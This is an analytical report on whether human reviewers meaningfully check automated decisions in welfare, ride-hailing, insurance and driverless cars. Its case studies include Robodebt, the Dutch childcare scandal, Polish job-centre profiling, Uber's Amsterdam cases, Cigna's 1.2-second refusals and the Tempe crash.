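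In a hypothetical case, a casual worker earns A$1,300 a fortnight for 10 fortnights and then has no work for the other 16. She claims benefits only while she is out of work, and correctly reports earning nothing. Under simplified rules, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and recipients can earn A$150 before losing 50 cents of it for every extra dollar.

She earned A$13,000 in the year, which averages A$500 over 26 fortnights. This is how each fortnight without work looks:

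| | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$325 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$175 |

Over 16 fortnights, she seems to owe A$2,800, though she owes nothing. If she had earned A$500 every fortnight, averaging would have given the right answer. The method therefore fails for people with irregular work, who are especially likely to move on and off benefits. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the practice for the official inquiry, writes on Austaxpolicy that it was particularly unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year start at different times.

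To clear herself, the worker has to show when she earned the money. The scheme covered payments back to the 2010–11 financial year, so she might need payslips that are several years old from an employer that has since closed. An official could have asked the employer for the dates before she got a letter. Instead, as a critic quoted by the legal magazine LSJ explains, the scheme shifted the burden of proof from the benefits agency to the recipient.

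Recipients did part of a reviewer's job without pay or training, and with money at stake. They had less information than an official would have. Someone who did not understand the calculation, or who assumed the government was right, might repay money they did not owe.

Some people challenged their debts and won. Tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. An appeal can cancel one person's debt without changing the rule that produced it, so other people will keep receiving debts based on the same rule unless someone in the agency looks for a pattern in the appeals it loses.

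The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Royal Commission, an official inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that averaging had not produced accurate results. It also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

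A class action settled in 2020 led to refunds and A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

### Dutch officials and unexplained flags

The Dutch tax authority, which paid childcare benefits, used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should check. Officials reviewed the high-risk files before making a decision, but according to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, they received no explanation of why the model had flagged a file. The authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

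An official who sees a flag without a reason does not know what to look for in the file. The Dutch model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. An official who knew that a flag rested partly on a parent's nationality could have recognised that it was not evidence of fraud. Without that information, the official had to search the whole file for a problem, and even an honest parent's paperwork may well contain a missing signature or a wrong date.

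Explanations alone would not have prevented the scandal, because the authority also applied repayment rules so harsh that a family could lose a full year's benefit over a small mistake. As in Michigan, an official could check a file carefully and still cause serious harm by following the rules.

### Why Polish job centres changed so few classifications

Polish job centres let staff override the software that sorted unemployed people into three categories. About half of the advisers (49.3%) did so at least once, but they changed only 0.58% of all classifications, according to ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

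These categories, called profiles, affected what help people could get. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. Roughly a third of unemployed people were in the third profile, for those furthest from finding work, and most of them got no support. They had no right to appeal.

Advisers had to type a justification if they disagreed with the software, but had nothing more to do if they agreed. As they typed, a highlighted message warned them that the system recorded every change, which the ministry could inspect. Advisers also feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned an override, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

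Advisers also had a heavy workload, with 234 unemployed people for every adviser in 2014. The interview that produced the classification had 24 questions, and the software answered eight of them from existing records. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, and the following year 69% took four minutes or less. Writing a justification could therefore take up a large share of the interview time.

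Overrides are not always this rare when they require extra work. Hotline staff in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to override a "mandatory" label, yet they did so about a third of the time. They could look up a family's records and form their own view, whereas many Polish advisers barely had time to ask the questions. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that research on oversight has focused on people's mental limitations and neglected such working conditions. The Polish evidence supports that argument, though it doesn't show how much each condition mattered.

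A rate this low could mean that the software is very accurate or that staff review its results in name only. High accuracy is unlikely, since 44% of the job centres called the classification useless in their daily work and 80% wanted changes to the system. The short interviews and the fear of repercussions suggest that the review is nominal, as also happens in private firms.

Advisers also influenced the result before the software calculated it. They asked open questions, then chose from a list of answers that the unemployed person could not see. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work had 22 options but did not include homelessness. One adviser chose "too much competition" if the main problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if it was the person's hygiene. Advisers also had to interpret conditional answers. If someone would commute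 for three hours a day only for a good salary, the adviser had to decide whether that counted as willingness to commute.

Some advisers went further and made sure a homeless person was placed in the third profile whatever the score. Advisers who chose answers to get the result they wanted had no need to override it, so the 0.58% understates how much people affected the classifications. Their choices did not necessarily improve the classifications. They left no record that anyone could compare with the person's actual situation, and the person could not correct an answer they never saw.

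The ministry had adjusted the scoring to put about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, without testing whether the profiles matched people's needs. Even with a complete record, there would be no independent standard for counting errors, so nobody could calculate what share of them human checks caught.

Poland's audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on narrower grounds, because the government rather than parliament had decided which personal data the system could use. The government abolished it in 2019.

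### A British fraud model now in use

New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to estimate the risk that a request is fraudulent. If the risk is high, an employee reviews the evidence and decides whether to pay. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an assessment of the model's fairness, calls this human decision the "ultimate safeguard".

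To limit automation bias, DWP does not show employees the risk score or tell them that the model sent the case. It also mixes in some randomly chosen low-risk requests, so a referral does not always signal suspicion. The Dutch officials did not know why a file was flagged either, but they knew it was high-risk. British staff have less reason to assume guilt at the start, although they may guess that most cases they receive are suspicious in some way.

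When staff approve a request that the model rated high-risk, the referral delays the median payment by one day. This short delay is far better than accusing people first and asking for evidence later. However, the median does not show how long the longest waits are, and the people waiting need money before their first benefit payment.

The fairness assessment compares how often the model flagged different groups and how often staff then refused to pay them. In the table, 1 means the same chance as the comparison group. The last column multiplies the other two to estimate the relative chance that a request was both flagged and refused.

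| Group | Flagged | Refused once flagged | Flagged and refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Compared with people aged 35–44* | | | |
| 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.0 |
| 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.4 |
| 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| *Compared with UK nationals* | | | |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.2 |

The model flagged people aged 55–65 almost three times as often as those aged 35–44, but staff were much less likely to refuse the older group once flagged. This is a good sign that staff do more than confirm the model's flags. They reduced the difference between these age groups but did not remove it.

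Staff barely changed the gap between UK and non-UK nationals. Fraud may have been equally common among flagged people in both groups, in which case staff were right to refuse them at the same rate. Or the same innocent features that led the model to flag people may have made staff suspicious too. DWP also points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may not come from the group it appears to. DWP plans to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality.

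The assessment cannot settle the question because DWP counts a referral as correct if the employee refuses to pay. Wrongly refusing an honest claimant therefore counts as a success for the model. DWP's main performance figure, that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample, depends on the same decisions. The figure is reasonable evidence that the model finds requests that staff will refuse, but not that those refusals are correct.

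DWP could test this without changing how it handles claims. Two employees could review the same sample of files without seeing each other's decisions, which would show how consistent they are. A Universal Credit claim continues after an advance is refused, so DWP could also check how many people refused an advance were later found entitled to the benefit. The rules for the two decisions differ, but a large number would be a warning that advances may be being wrongly refused.

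The government's public record of the tool, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in December 2025, says little about the people who do this work. It lists the required training as "N/A" and withholds how often DWP uses the model. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* estimates that the model scores about a million people a year. Claimants can appeal in the ordinary way but have no separate process for cases the model selected.

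Outside scrutiny has had some effect. DWP agreed to publish its analysis of bias after a parliamentary committee criticised it for not doing enough to understand the impact of machine learning, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. But when the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into possible discrimination by nationality, it sought assurance from DWP and closed the matter without further action (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

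### Avola and the errors nobody counts

One Dutch city uses software called Avola to help decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that developers have translated from the law, and does not predict fraud. A caseworker makes the final decision. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied Avola with eight people from the city, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society groups.

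In its public register of algorithms, the city emphasises that the caseworker has the final say. It also reports there that it has assessed the software's effects on fundamental rights, but it does not publish the assessment. The researchers obtained a copy and found no evidence of rights violations. They also found that the city did not track error rates. When asked how it measured errors, the city had answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached".

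The city may be right that errors are rare, since software that applies fixed rules can be very reliable when the rules are correct and the data are up to date. But the MiDAS cases show that one bad rule can affect thousands of people, including those whose cases staff had handled. Caseworkers may also be less alert to mistakes if they think Avola simply applies the law.

A participant from a civil society group worried that caseworkers might have too little time to disagree with Avola, especially if they had to justify doing so to quality-control staff. The study did not observe caseworkers at work, so it does not show whether this happens. If the participant was right, the city has the same problem as the Polish job centres, where only disagreeing took effort.

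Complaints might reveal mistakes that caseworkers miss, but the city sends each complaint to the caseworker who handled the case. De Troya and colleagues warn that if nobody then combines the complaints, a faulty rule could look like a series of unrelated mistakes. The city could look for faulty rules by recording why caseworkers reject Avola's recommendations and why complaints succeed, then checking whether the same rule is repeatedly involved. It would also need to re-examine a random sample of accepted recommendations, because neither record will include mistakes that both the caseworker and the claimant miss.

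## Company sign-off: dismissed drivers and refused insurance claims

Like the Dutch city that uses Avola, companies often respond to doubts about automated decisions by saying that an employee makes the final decision. Outsiders can seldom check this, because the company holds the records of what the employee did. But four drivers took the ride-hailing company Uber to court in Amsterdam, where Uber had to defend its staff's reviews. In the United States, journalists obtained internal records showing how quickly doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed refusals.

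### Two reviewers in Kraków

Uber uses software to look for fraud, such as drivers taking needless detours to raise the fare. It had permanently closed the four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which ended their income from the app. EU data protection law generally bars companies from making such serious decisions without meaningful human involvement, so the case depended on what Uber's staff had done.

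According to Uber, its software checked for fraud using dozens of rules, and a risk team in Kraków investigated the cases it flagged. The team had instructions to consider other facts as well as the software's findings. Uber closed an account only if two members of the team agreed.

Requiring two people to agree can be a strong safeguard if they work independently. If each would reject 40% of the software's false accusations, 36% would get past both (0.6 × 0.6). If the second person always accepts the first person's decision, 60% would get through.

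In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that what Uber described was "meaningful human intervention", the law firm De Clercq reports. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in the cases of three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, it did so because Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. When Uber messaged the drivers that they had lost their accounts, it did not tell them what they had done.

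The court concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than symbolic, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases where the risk team talked to a suspended driver before making a final decision.

The remaining driver lost. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved.

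Talking to the driver matters because location data can show a detour but not the reason for it. The driver might have avoided a closed road or followed a passenger's directions. Two careful reviewers who see only the trip data could both mistake the detour for fraud.

An interview doesn't prove that the decision was right, though, because the interviewer may have already made up their mind. The court was deciding whether people had taken a meaningful part in the decisions, not whether the drivers had committed fraud, so we can't tell from the ruling how many false accusations the risk team caught.

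Uber could have made a better case with records of how often and why the team cleared drivers the software had flagged. Such records would at least show that staff sometimes overruled the software.

### What the drivers were entitled to know

The court also ordered Uber to tell the three successful drivers which factors had counted in the decision and, in general terms, how much weight each had. Uber argued that this would reveal trade secrets about its fraud checks. The court held that trade secrets did not justify withholding everything.

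The driver whom Uber had interviewed did not get this explanation, because the court limited the right to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Metikoš (2023) criticises that limit in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. The limit also lets a company avoid the duty to explain its software by adding a genuine reviewer, even though the driver needs the explanation just as much to challenge the result.

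The drivers did not get their answers immediately after winning. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### Deactivations without a reviewer

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for decisions that it found were made without any human involvement. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French regulator CNIL, the decisions were temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. They took place between 2018 and 2022, and the Dutch authority says Uber has since stopped the practice, PPC Land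 reports.

Uber is appealing the fine. It says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief, according to Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

Even if Uber is right about permanent deactivations, drivers under suspicion are still not fully protected. A reviewer can reopen an account after a suspension, but by then the driver has lost working days. A review before the suspension would prevent that loss, but would leave some fraudulent drivers on the road for longer.

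In a class action that goes beyond deactivation, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber also breaks the law by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human involvement, according to the Dutch court register, Rechtspraak. If the foundation wins, Uber could hardly have someone approve each ride, for the same reason that Grab does not review the thousands of allocations it makes each minute. People could more realistically set limits on the software and investigate complaints.

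### The Platform Work Directive

In 2024, the EU adopted the Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps. There are about 43 million of them in the EU, and under the directive only a human may decide to suspend or fire them, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). The directive also gives workers access to human review of significant decisions and lets them contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

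The member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only four of the 27 (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) did so on time, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

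The new rules alone will not settle disputes like the one in Amsterdam. Uber already said that two people had made each decision, and another company could say the same under the directive. Drivers will still need evidence of what those people did. The right to a review may help more, because it gives a driver who was never interviewed a chance to explain the detour.

Review of dismissals also comes too late to prevent some of the harm. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, that they accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Drivers who accept these rides keep their accounts, so there is no dismissal to review.

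### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal Cigna documents about software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The documents included figures, which the Amsterdam court had lacked. PxDx checks whether the treatment on a bill matches a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. It approves some matching claims automatically and sends others to company doctors in large batches for refusal. The doctors could reject these claims as medically unnecessary without opening the patient's file.

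The documents show that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, refused about 60,000 in a single month.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. The table compares this with the time needed for even a brief look at each file.

| Time per refusal | 300,000 refusals | One doctor's 60,000 refusals |
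|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 20 hours |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 5 minutes | 25,000 hours | 5,000 hours |

The longest month has 744 hours, so Dopke could not have spent a minute on each claim even by working day and night.

The 1.2-second average could come from a doctor who spends two minutes on a list of 100 claims and then signs them all. That doctor might skim the whole list, or study one claim and approve the other 99 refusals unread. Either way, almost none of the patients gets an individual medical judgment, so the average is very clear evidence that the review was nominal.

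How long a proper review takes depends on what the reviewer has to examine. Readers in the British mammography study took about 25 seconds over a scan with no marks, and this was a real examination because everything they needed was in the images. An insurance doctor deciding whether a test was necessary may have to read about symptoms and earlier treatment. A very short time can therefore rule out a proper review, but a longer time doesn't prove there was one, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

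The times also don't show how many refusals were wrong. If the list of accepted diagnoses is good, a doctor who signs everything unread will be right most of the time. To find out, Cigna would have to reopen a random sample of refused claims and have doctors examine the full files.

Cigna says the system lets it pay claims quickly and gives its doctors time for more complex reviews. It also says a refusal should not cost patients anything extra if they use a provider in its network. ProPublica reporter Maya Miller, in a broadcast transcribed by OPB, agreed that the system approves some claims automatically but replied that the investigation was about the claims it refuses.

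Cigna's point about saving time is reasonable for approvals, which rarely need a doctor, but weaker as a defence of refusals. Cigna can argue that its list is accurate enough to refuse claims without individual review, but the doctors' signatures add little to that argument.

In July 2023 Cigna members filed a class action in federal court in Sacramento, Associated Press (2023) reported. They allege that Cigna broke a California requirement to review claims individually. Their complaint accuses Cigna of failing to carry out a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, according to The Hospitalist. These reports cover the allegations, not any later ruling. The complaint repeats the figures of 300,000 refusals and 1.2 seconds, so it does not independently confirm either one.

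### How many wrong refusals can appeals repair?

An insurer might accept quick refusals because patients can appeal. The person handling the appeal would then be the first to examine the file properly.

After the investigation, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Cigna that about 80% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, ProPublica reported. The figure covers requests for approval before treatment, so it may not apply to the bills that PxDx processed. Rodgers raised it only as a possible guide to Cigna's commercial plans.

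A high reversal rate does not establish that the insurer makes many mistakes or that appeals fix them. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so uncontested refusals may be sounder. Some appeals also succeed because the patient's doctor sends information that the insurer did not have when it first refused the claim.

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, 40 patients appeal and 32 of them win. The success rate is 80%, as in the letter, but the number of appeals is invented. If every successful appeal corrects a real mistake, the share of mistakes that appeals repair depends on how many there were:

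| Wrong refusals among the 1,000 | Repaired on appeal | Left unrepaired | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | 18 | 64% |
| 300 | 32 | 268 | 11% |
| 800 | 32 | 768 | 4% |

The insurer would report the same 80% in all three cases. To find out which row describes the insurer, someone would have to examine refusals that nobody appealed.

If 10% of wrongly refused patients appeal and 80% of those win, appeals correct 8% of the wrong refusals. At the same success rate, 62.5% would have to appeal to correct half.

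Michigan later reviewed unemployment fraud findings that nobody had appealed, a rare check on how many wrong decisions appeals miss. Even if claimants had won every appeal, appeals would account for only about a tenth of all reversals. Patients with a modest medical bill have less reason to appeal than claimants facing fraud penalties, and some will simply pay.

In a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, cited by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents did not know of their right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them.

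Drivers' experiences also suggest that many automated accusations turn out to be wrong. Nearly a third of the platform workers whom Human Rights Watch surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. The figures come from workers' own accounts, and workers may not know whether software or a person deactivated them. The figures also don't show how many of the others were innocent but failed to prove it.

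### Medicare's pilot with AI screening

Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began testing a similar division of labour in January 2026. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments before patients receive them. Clinicians make the final decision on refusals, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests Algorithms to Streamline Prior Authorization*.

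The pilot covers six states and could affect nearly 6.5 million patients, as Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* (2026) reports. It is due to run until the end of 2031. The treatments range from skin substitutes to knee surgery, and Medicare's managers chose them because they see a high risk of fraud or waste in them. The new checks apply to treatment from 15 January 2026, according to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare.

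Requiring a clinician only for refusals makes sense if wrongly denying care is worse than paying for an unnecessary procedure. The clinician can approve care that the software would refuse, but does not check requests that the software wrongly approves. Cigna's doctors had the same role and formal power, so the rule alone does not guarantee a careful review. Under Medicare's arrangement, the decision comes before treatment, so a refused patient does not face an unexpected bill, but a patient who needs the treatment has to wait.

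Senator Cantwell's office published early figures on those waits from the University of Washington's hospitals, dated 20 April 2026. Answers took an average of 15–20 days, whether or not the request was urgent. Before the pilot, urgent requests had taken one day and standard ones three. Almost 100 patients were waiting for steroid injections for pain because of the delays.

These figures come from one hospital system in the pilot's first months, and some of the delay may disappear as staff get used to the process. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued to obtain records of the pilot, says the roughly 1,000 pages it released show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. The pages include contracts, internal status reports and complaints from medical providers. Complaints can reveal problems, but they are a poor measure of how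 common those problems are, because providers have little reason to write in when a request goes smoothly.

A long wait also doesn't mean a thorough review, because a request can spend three weeks in a queue and then get a few seconds of a clinician's attention. To tell whether the clinicians are doing more than Cigna's doctors did, Medicare would need to record how long they spend on each file and how often they reject a refusal the software suggests.

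## Safety drivers, remote helpers and hidden reviewers: workers who make automation function

Uber and Cigna pointed to their staff as evidence that people made the final decisions. Companies that sell driverless rides or checkout-free shopping have less reason to mention their staff, because each worker makes the service look less automatic. Some of these workers watch a machine for hours in case it fails. Others respond from another country when it sends a query, or check its results after the customer has left.

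### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself when it killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

This timeline of the crash comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data and a driver-facing camera.

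| Seconds before impact | The car's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts that she will stay out of the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
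| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and begins a one-second pause before any emergency braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, which made it harder to predict that she would keep walking into the car's path.

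Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard again and the driver was supposed to take over, although she received no alert. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, not if it could only make one less severe. Uber had reduced false alarms by relying on the driver to catch real emergencies.

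While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent about a third of the time looking down towards the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. According to streaming records, her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash.

### How one driver became the last safeguard

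Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other took notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A new tablet had made the note-taking easier, but the driver sometimes had to look away from the road to use it and had no colleague to notice if she stopped paying attention.

The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber switched these off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test with a real car and a dummy also suggested that the system could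 have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

Every car had a camera facing the driver, so Uber could have caught Vasquez's behaviour earlier, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber identified 18 drivers who had broken its ban on phones. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The true number was probably higher, because Uber usually checked recordings only after someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

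These choices left Vasquez alone to monitor a system that usually worked, a job that Bainbridge had warned people do badly. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB calls the tendency to stop watching such a system "automation complacency" and concludes that Uber did too little to prevent it.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and left Volvo's safety systems on, after changing the frequency of its own radars. A new camera system immediately sent an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. These changes show that better safeguards were possible, although Uber also made the task easier by cutting its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph.

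### Who took the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The NTSB does not decide legal liability.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the prosecutor in another Arizona county. In a short letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but did not explain why. She also thought the video probably misrepresented the scene, and recommended that an expert work out what the driver should have been able to see.

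The case then went back to the original office. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to a Reuters report by Shepardson. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Her lawyers said she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone, which she had put by the console. The camera recorded her eyes but not the phone by the console, so the evidence that she looked away is stronger than the evidence of what she was looking at. Uber would look worse if she was reading work messages, but she still would not have been watching the road.

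### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the Tempe crash as an example of how blame can fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish wrote before prosecutors charged Vasquez, but the local police chief had said within days of the crash that Uber would probably not be at fault.

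Elish's other examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disengaged, and pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft had to take over. They reacted wrongly amid a confusing series of alarms, and news coverage concentrated on their mistakes. In the 1980s, however, the press blamed the machine rather than its operators when the Therac-25, used for radiation therapy, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had given no dose.

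Vasquez had much more control than the Air France pilots. She had a clear view, working brakes and training that covered pedestrians stepping into the road, and she knew the rule against phones. The prosecutor told the judge, "The defendant had one job and one job only." Her defence replied that without a second employee in the car, a crash was only a matter of time.

The prosecutor's argument is good evidence that Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but it does not explain why only she faced criminal charges. She controlled where she looked, but not the software's braking rules, the number of people in the car or whether anyone checked the recordings. Elish's idea therefore fits the criminal case better than the NTSB's investigation, which spread responsibility widely. Bad management is not always a crime, so there may have been a sound legal reason not to charge Uber, but Polk's letter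 does not include one.

### Advising a car from another country

When Waymo's driverless taxis run into difficulty, people elsewhere help them. The company's chief safety officer revealed at a US Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 that some of these helpers work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Two weeks later, Waymo gave more details in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had questioned seven companies and whose office published the replies (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Waymo had about 70 remote helpers on duty at any time, roughly half in the United States and half in the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the fleet at 3,000 cars. These figures date from February and may have changed, because Waymo was expanding to 15 US cities by August, according to The Star's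 *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

In the simplest requests, a remote helper checks whether a car is empty or clean. In a harder case, the helper might suggest a path around an obstacle. The car's software determines whether to follow the suggestion and does all the steering and braking. Only staff in the United States deal with collisions and the police.

A remote driver would control the steering and brakes over a data connection, so even a short delay could be dangerous. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from abroad. A car at 45 mph travels about five metres in 250 milliseconds, but the same delay hardly matters when a worker is advising a car that has stopped.

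Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. Specially trained US staff can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, though as of February they had used this only in training. Tesla gives its staff more control, letting them drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

A Waymo car contacts its remote helpers when it encounters a situation it cannot interpret clearly, so they do not have to monitor the road for hours, as Vasquez's job required. However, they cannot catch a mistake unless the car requests help. They also take seconds to answer, and in Tempe the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Waymo leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car.

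The arrangement also reverses the usual direction of review, because the software checks the person's advice. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous suggestions. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car relied on wrong information from a helper and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The incident shows that software, like a human reviewer, can miss mistakes, though a single case does not show how often this happens.

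### How much help do the cars need?

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often people help their cars. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. It also argued that the raw number of requests would reveal little, because the car resolves the vast majority of them before anyone answers.

The published staffing figures still set a rough limit on how much remote helpers can do. If the figures are right, people cannot be driving most of Waymo's cars remotely. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars made about 400,000 paid trips a week, so the helpers had at most 1.8 minutes per trip on average, including time spent waiting for requests. The cars also drove more than four million miles a week. At an average of 20 mph, that would be 200,000 hours of driving, or 17 for every hour a helper was on duty.

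Remote helpers could still be essential, because a taxi that needs ten seconds of help on a trip may be unable to finish without it. To show how much the cars depend on people, Waymo would need to publish how often a helper's answer changed what a car did, and how often a car could not continue without an answer. It could also report how often the advice was wrong and how often the car did not follow it.

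Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, rejects the industry's distinction and argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers. That goes too far if "driving" means steering and braking, but Koopman is right on the main point that what matters is whether the car and its helpers are safe together. Waymo reports that, over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas. The cars had remote help available, so this is encouraging evidence about the combination, but it cannot show what the helpers contributed.

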